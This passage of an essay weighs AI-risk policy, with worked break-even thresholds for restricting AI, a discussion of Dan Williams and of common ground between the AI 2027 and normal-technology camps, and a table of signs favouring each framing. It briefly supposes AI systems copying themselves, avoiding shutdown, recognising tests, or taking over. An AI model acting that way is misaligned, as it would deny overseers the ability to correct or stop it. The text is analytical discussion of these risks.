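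These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. They provide less evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between individuals and institutions, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

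### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose a government can restrict advanced AI at a cost of 5 units. If AI is dangerous, development without restrictions will lead to a loss of 100 units, and restriction would halve that loss. Call the probability that the danger is real *p*. Restriction then saves 50*p* on average, so it is worthwhile if

50*p* > 5

which means that *p* has to be above 10%.

Restriction may have other costs. Suppose it brings a 2% chance that the few people who still control advanced AI establish a permanent tyranny, which would also be a loss of 100. That adds 2 units to the cost, and the threshold rises to 14%. Or suppose restriction delays medicine and other benefits worth 10 units, but only if the danger is not real, since a catastrophe would have destroyed those benefits anyway. The condition becomes

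50*p* > 5 + 10(1 − *p*)

and the threshold is 25%.

| What the calculation includes | Restriction pays if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 10% |
| A 2% chance of tyranny | 14% |
| Delayed benefits | 25% |
| Tyranny and delayed benefits | 28% |
| Restriction prevents only a tenth of the loss, because other countries carry on | 50% |
| The catastrophe counts as 10,000 units, because future generations matter | 0.1% |
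| The same, with a 2% chance of a tyranny that also counts as 10,000 | 4.1% |

In the basic case, the worried group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, should favour restriction, and the sceptics, who put it at 0.12%, should oppose it. If tyranny and delay are included, both groups should oppose restriction. If the catastrophe counts as 10,000 units and restriction has no side effects, both should favour it. The two groups can therefore move from disagreement to agreement without changing their forecasts.

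People's values mostly affect how large they judge the loss from extinction to be, which depends on whether they count people who do not yet exist. But large stakes do not automatically favour restriction, because a permanent tyranny would also waste much of the future. Anyone who multiplies the loss from extinction by a hundred to account for future people should consider doing the same for the loss from tyranny.

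One of the institute's sceptics said a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. In the basic case, this makes sense only if restriction is still worthwhile at 1%, which requires a loss of at least 1,000 units or a restriction that sacrifices much less.

The estimates are shaky. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number for a question with so many parts, and quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. A rough estimate is good enough if it is far above or below the threshold. But most of the thresholds in the table lie between 2% and 28%, as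 do many of the estimates.

Cheaper measures avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose independent audits cost 0.1 units and prevent a twentieth of the loss. They are worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2%, and they need not keep anyone from using AI, so people with very different estimates of that probability can support them.

### Direction, speed and common ground

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) examines three predictions that often go together: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams separates the direction of each prediction from its speed and scale.

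Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, because these predictions together amount to the largest and fastest change in history, and such claims need extraordinary evidence. But the best sceptical arguments imply only that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven, and that society will change more gradually. Drug trials and cautious hospitals, for instance, are reasons to expect the same changes to come later. Williams adds that the sceptics have no decisive argument even about speed, so public decisions should allow for the possibility that they are wrong.

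The institute's sceptics fit this description well, since they expected very powerful AI this century but thought humans would remain in charge for centuries. Speed still matters a great deal, because a society with 400 years to adapt can correct mistakes that would be fatal to one with four. The three predictions also don't cover whether AI will be aligned or who will own it, so someone could accept all of them and expect abundance. Williams has a strong case against treating superintelligence as a fantasy, but it does not show that the existential risk framing should come first.

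Some of the best-known opponents in this debate had already found points of agreement. Three members of the *AI 2027* team joined Narayanan and Kapoor to list eleven of them in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The list followed a workshop in July 2025 at which some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

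Their dividing line is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would stop being normal if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The *AI 2027* team thought this more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

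Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the *AI 2027* team on much of policy. Nobody has solved alignment, so both groups think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from decisions about things such as nuclear weapons. Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits. Governments need enough expertise to follow what companies are doing, and should watch for rapid AI self-improvement that is kept secret. Most of these steps are much less burdensome than a ban. The two groups still differ about later AI, because the *AI 2027* team thinks alignment will be essential once AI can defeat other safeguards, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those safeguards.

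Opponents can also make the same mistake. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof, although people had chosen the problem. All five also expected that even in 2029 AI might not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, and that expectation may hold up longer.

### Signs to watch for

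Kapoor and colleagues say they are working on measurements that would show which of their two futures is approaching. The institute's project suggests that such measurements may narrow the disagreement only slightly. The institute looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk from AI by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier.

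The Forecasting Research Institute also illustrates how much the answer to a fairly informative question might change a person's estimate of the risk. Someone who starts at 25% might fall to about 6% after one answer or rise to about 30% after the other. A sceptic who starts at 1% might rise to 3.4% or fall to 0.4%, so the two would still disagree after learning the answer.

Some of the signs in this table come from proponents or critics, and the rest follow from the arguments for each framing.

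| Framing | Would count in its favour | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | AI systems copy themselves, avoid shutdown or keep pursuing a goal after their task has ended, more often as they improve | Several much stronger generations pass demanding tests that they cannot recognise as tests |
| Normal technology | AI's abilities race ahead while productivity, jobs and organisations change slowly | A laboratory automates the whole research loop, and the effects soon reach ordinary businesses |
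| Social power | Profits and decisions collect in a few companies or offices, and people lose the practical ability to refuse | Many suppliers compete, and workers, customers and voters often get their way |
| Economic abundance | Medicine, legal help and housing take a shrinking share of an ordinary income | Output rises for years while ordinary incomes buy no more |
| Autonomous computation | Attempts to predict or verify AI's behaviour keep failing as systems grow | Engineers give useful guarantees about very capable systems, and the guarantees hold |
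| Posthuman transition | AI runs its own mines, factories and power stations without people | AI still depends on people for these things after many decades |

A sign is most useful if people agree in advance how to interpret it. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan had said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his view considerably. Agents can now finish a week's programming, but none of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. Either side could claim these results as support, because nobody specified how general the assistant had to be.

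The same event can also support several framings. If a company automated its whole research loop, that would strengthen the case for existential risk, and it would also support the social power framing because the company's owners would gain a great deal of power. The table is therefore better for testing each framing separately than for choosing one of them.

Observation can only partly test some of the framings. Years without an AI takeover would be expected if AI is safe, but also if it is not yet strong enough to succeed. The warning signs can raise or lower the probability of one, but the only decisive observation, a takeover itself, would come too late to help. The social-power framing is easy to test if its supporters say beforehand which outcomes would surprise them, but untestable if they can explain any outcome by finding somebody whose interests it served.

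Observing an AI system cannot show that there is no faster way to predict its behaviour than running it, though a mathematical proof might settle this for a particular program.

The posthuman framing is the hardest to test. Measurements could show that AI no longer depends on people, but not whether people ought to welcome this. They may not even show whether the AI feels anything.
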